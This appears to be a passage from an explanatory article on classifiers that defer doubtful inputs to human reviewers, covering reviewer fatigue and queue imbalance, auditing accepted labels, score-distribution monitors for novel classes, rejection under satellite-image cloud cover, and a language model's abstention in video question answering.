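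The right-hand side is the classifier's confidence if its probabilities are accurate. At a confidence of 0.70, the system should defer to a reviewer who is right on 80% of such inputs and keep its own label if the reviewer is right on only 60%. The rule is unreliable on new classes because softmax confidence is unreliable there. If the classifier labels a dog "cat" with a confidence of 0.97, a system using this figure will rarely defer, although the reviewer would recognize the dog at once.

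People also tend to fail on the same inputs as the classifier. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, participants who didn't see the model's label were right on 66.3% of the pictures the model had classified correctly, but on only 50.5% of those it had misclassified, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A reviewer's accuracy on ordinary inputs is therefore a poor predictor of how many of the classifier's errors review will fix.

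A reviewer's accuracy also varies. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning but 71.70% in the late morning. For every 1,000 healthy patients, false alarms would rise from about 173 to 283.

Mou and colleagues propose a system that tracks whether the reviewer's recent decisions were right and defers to the reviewer less often when they start making mistakes. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, it did better than a policy that ignores time. The reviewers were all simulated, though some followed the accuracy of real annotators over a session. The system also needs someone to establish whether the reviewer was right, and Mou and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback may be late, wrong or missing.

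The mix of cases in the queue can affect reviewers too. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that deferral methods disproportionately reject inputs from rare classes. In one set of chest X-rays, the rarer class made up 3.21% of the training images. At 90% coverage, a threshold on confidence rejected 48.3% of its test images. If the class is equally common in use, 10,000 scans include 321 from it, and about 155 of those are among the 1,000 rejected. The class then makes up about 16% of the queue, about five times its share of all scans.

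Deferring more inputs from rare classes to people is often desirable, because classifiers tend to make more mistakes on those classes. But people can become less accurate when most of the inputs they review come from one class. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 participants to classify 150 deferred pictures of galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. Participants whose pictures came mostly from one class were less accurate on that class than participants with a balanced set, whichever class it was.

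Exploratory analyses suggest that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt their own judgment after seeing the same answer many times. Telling reviewers what mix to expect might therefore help. The participants needed no expertise and worked on pictures the researchers had selected by hand, so the size of the effect could differ a lot for radiologists with a live queue.

### Auditing the accepted labels

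A reviewer who sees only rejected inputs can't find the ones that the classifier accepts but mislabels. These errors are more dangerous because they reach the user unchecked.

The errors a system accepts can also outnumber the ones it defers. The camera system deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test pictures. Its models were right on 57.7% of the deferred pictures and 97.8% of the others. If these percentages are simple shares of the pictures, the models made about 550 errors that a person would have had a chance to correct and about 3,300, or about six in seven of the total, that nobody would have looked at.

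A reject option may also make users less careful with the labels they receive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs. In aviation and monitoring tasks, this has led people to overlook problems that an automated system failed to flag. A user who knows the classifier withholds doubtful labels may assume the labels it does give are reliable.

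The remedy is to check a random sample of accepted labels. If 2% of them are wrong, an audit of 300 finds six errors on average. The chance that it finds none is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. An audit of this size is much less reliable for rarer errors:

| Share of accepted labels that are wrong | Average number of errors in the audit | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 3 | 4.9% |
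| 0.1% | 0.3 | 74% |

Suppose one accepted input in a thousand is a dog labeled "cat". A system that accepts 8,000 inputs a day then makes this mistake eight times a day, but an audit of 300 of those inputs will probably include none of the mistakes. Ten consecutive daily audits of that size would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

A single audit also gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If it finds six errors among 300 labels, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.7% to 4.3%. An increase from three errors one day to nine the next may be due to chance.

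The random sample of accepted labels has to include some with high confidence. Checking only labels that barely passed the threshold would find more errors per hour, but it would miss a dog mislabeled with a confidence of 0.97. A developer can check extra labels near the threshold as long as they are kept separate from the random sample.

Auditors should judge each input before they see the system's label, because a wrong label can mislead them, as it misled participants in Bondi and colleagues' study. The effect may be smaller on accepted inputs, which are usually easier. Auditors also need the option of answering "none of these", or they too will have to give a wrong label to any input that fits none of the classes.

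Auditing 300 inputs a day adds 15% to a review load of 2,000. Mixing the audited inputs into the ordinary queue would keep reviewers from knowing which ones the system had accepted and make the queue less one-sided.

### Monitoring batches of scores

A program can look for changes in the inputs without human labels. *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment* (Jafarzadeh, Ahmad and colleagues, 2020) compares the scores in each batch of inputs with the scores from a period when the system was working well. Familiar inputs sometimes get low scores too, so an unusual number of low scores in a batch is better evidence than a single low score that new classes have become more common.

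The simplest monitor tracks the average confidence, but an average can stay the same while the distribution changes. Jafarzadeh and colleagues therefore also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. If the reference scores have mean m and standard deviation s, the batch has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and both follow a bell curve, the divergence is

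KL = ln(s / σ) + (σ² + (μ − m)²) / (2s²) − ½

Suppose the reference scores have a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.20. A batch with the same mean and standard deviation has a divergence of zero. If the standard deviation rises to 0.25 and the mean stays at 0.85, the divergence rises to 0.058, but a monitor that tracks only the average detects no change. Confidence can't exceed 1, so the researchers adjust the calculation for a bell curve cut off at 1.

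They tested the monitors on simulated streams of 4,000 images, using a network trained on the thousand ImageNet classes. In the first half of each stream, 1% of the images came from classes absent from training. In the second half, that share rose to between 2% and 25%. With batches of 100 images, the smallest change adds only one novel image per batch on average. The monitors that used the whole distribution did much better than the one that tracked average confidence.

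When the researchers set the threshold high enough to avoid all false alarms, even the best monitor missed the change in 5.68% of tests. They attribute the misses to novel images whose features overlap with those of known classes. For example, if dogs are novel and get the same confidence scores as cats, a known class, the distribution of scores stays the same however many dogs arrive.

Counting the predicted labels can reveal some of these cases. Suppose a system normally accepts 8,000 inputs a day and labels a third of them "cat". If it also accepts 200 dogs and labels them all "cat", the number of "cat" labels will be about three standard deviations above the expected third of accepted inputs. But a real increase in cats could have the same effect, so someone still has to inspect a sample.

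The score monitor has a similar ambiguity. Jafarzadeh and colleagues assume that the classifier makes errors about equally often in every class. If it is usually less confident about trucks, an increase in ordinary trucks can set off the monitor's alarm.

Larger batches make the monitor more accurate but delay the warning. At 10,000 inputs a day, a batch of 100 fills in about 14 minutes. If each batch has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the system averages one false alarm a day. For batches of 20 to 25 images, Jafarzadeh and colleagues got better results from a score based on distances between features than from softmax confidence.

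### Satellite images under heavy cloud

A developer with few reviewers might reject a fixed share of inputs, such as the 10% with the lowest confidence. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested this policy in *Beyond Accuracy* on 16 networks that classify satellite and aerial images. They added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels of severity. The test was retrospective and covered covariate shift, with no new classes.

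On clean images, rejecting the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy on the rest. The improvement shrank to zero as the images got worse, and a few networks did slightly worse with rejection. The researchers conclude that rejecting low-confidence predictions can't remove errors that the networks make confidently.

However, this result is partly due to the networks' low accuracy. At 15% accuracy, 85% of the labels are wrong, so rejecting 10% can't help much even with a perfect score. The table compares the networks' average results with the best possible gain from rejecting 10% and with the excess AURC (e-AURC) of a random ranking. The random-ranking figures are approximate because they use the average accuracy of all the networks.

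| Images | Accuracy | Best possible gain in accuracy | e-AURC | e-AURC of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 9.3 points | 0.038 | 0.146 |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | 3.8 points | 0.187 | 0.367 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | 1.7 points | 0.201 | 0.285 |

The ranking got worse as cloud increased. It was about a quarter of the way from perfect to random on clean images, about halfway at the third level of cloud, and about 70% of the way at the fifth. Confidence still contained some information about which labels were wrong, but a system that always accepts 90% of its inputs could make little use of it.

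At the highest level, cloud covered the whole image. A useful system would have rejected nearly every image, which a fixed rejection rate prevents. A fixed confidence threshold can reject more images as they get worse, but only if confidence falls far enough. Almost all the networks became more overconfident as the images got worse. Temperature scaling on clean images didn't help. For the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, calibration error at the third level of cloud was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

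Lehmann and colleagues suggest checking the features for signs of shift instead of relying on confidence, though they didn't test whether this improves rejection. For cloud, a separate cloud detector or a radar image might be more useful than any score from the classifier.

### A language model that can decline

A language model can act as a classifier if the prompt lists the possible answers. Unlike a network with a fixed set of softmax outputs, it can also be allowed to choose none of them. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model. The model received video frames and a question with five possible answers. The prompt told it to choose one, or abstain if the frames didn't contain enough evidence, and to state its confidence.

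The model was allowed to decline but almost never did. In the main test of 300 questions, three replies were unreadable and at most one of the others gave no usable answer, yet 23.6% of the answers it gave were wrong. Rejecting answers with a stated confidence below 0.71 worked much better than relying on the model to decline, reducing the error rate to 9.4% at a coverage of 63.7%.

Ortiz then cut the number of frames from about 18 to 6. The model's median confidence stayed at 0.9, which Ortiz takes as evidence that it doesn't recognize when information is missing. With the same threshold, the results were:

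| Frames | Error rate without a threshold | Coverage with the threshold | Error rate with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 18 | 23.6% | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 6 | 27.4% | 53.7% | 9.3% |

These figures are better than Ortiz's conclusion suggests. Confidence should follow the chance of being right, not the number of frames, and many questions can be answered from a few frames. The overall error rate rose by 3.8 percentage points, while average confidence fell by about 3 points. The threshold rejected more answers and kept the error rate among the accepted ones almost unchanged.

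Ortiz's example of an overconfident mistake also fits this reading. The question was how a brown dog held down a white one. The model answered correctly with a confidence of 1.00 when given 18 frames, but wrongly with a confidence of 0.70 when given 6, just low enough for the threshold to reject.

A separate test, which used the probabilities the model assigned to the five answer letters, provides somewhat better evidence for the problem. With only the first half of each video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but average confidence fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. With only the second half, accuracy was 78.7% and average confidence was 0.872. The test had 300 questions, so part of these drops in accuracy may be due to chance.

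This retrospective test covered one model on one dataset, and each question had a correct answer among its five options. It therefore measured how the model handled missing evidence. It did not test whether the model would decline to choose when every option was wrong, as a classifier for airplanes, cats and trucks should when shown a dog.
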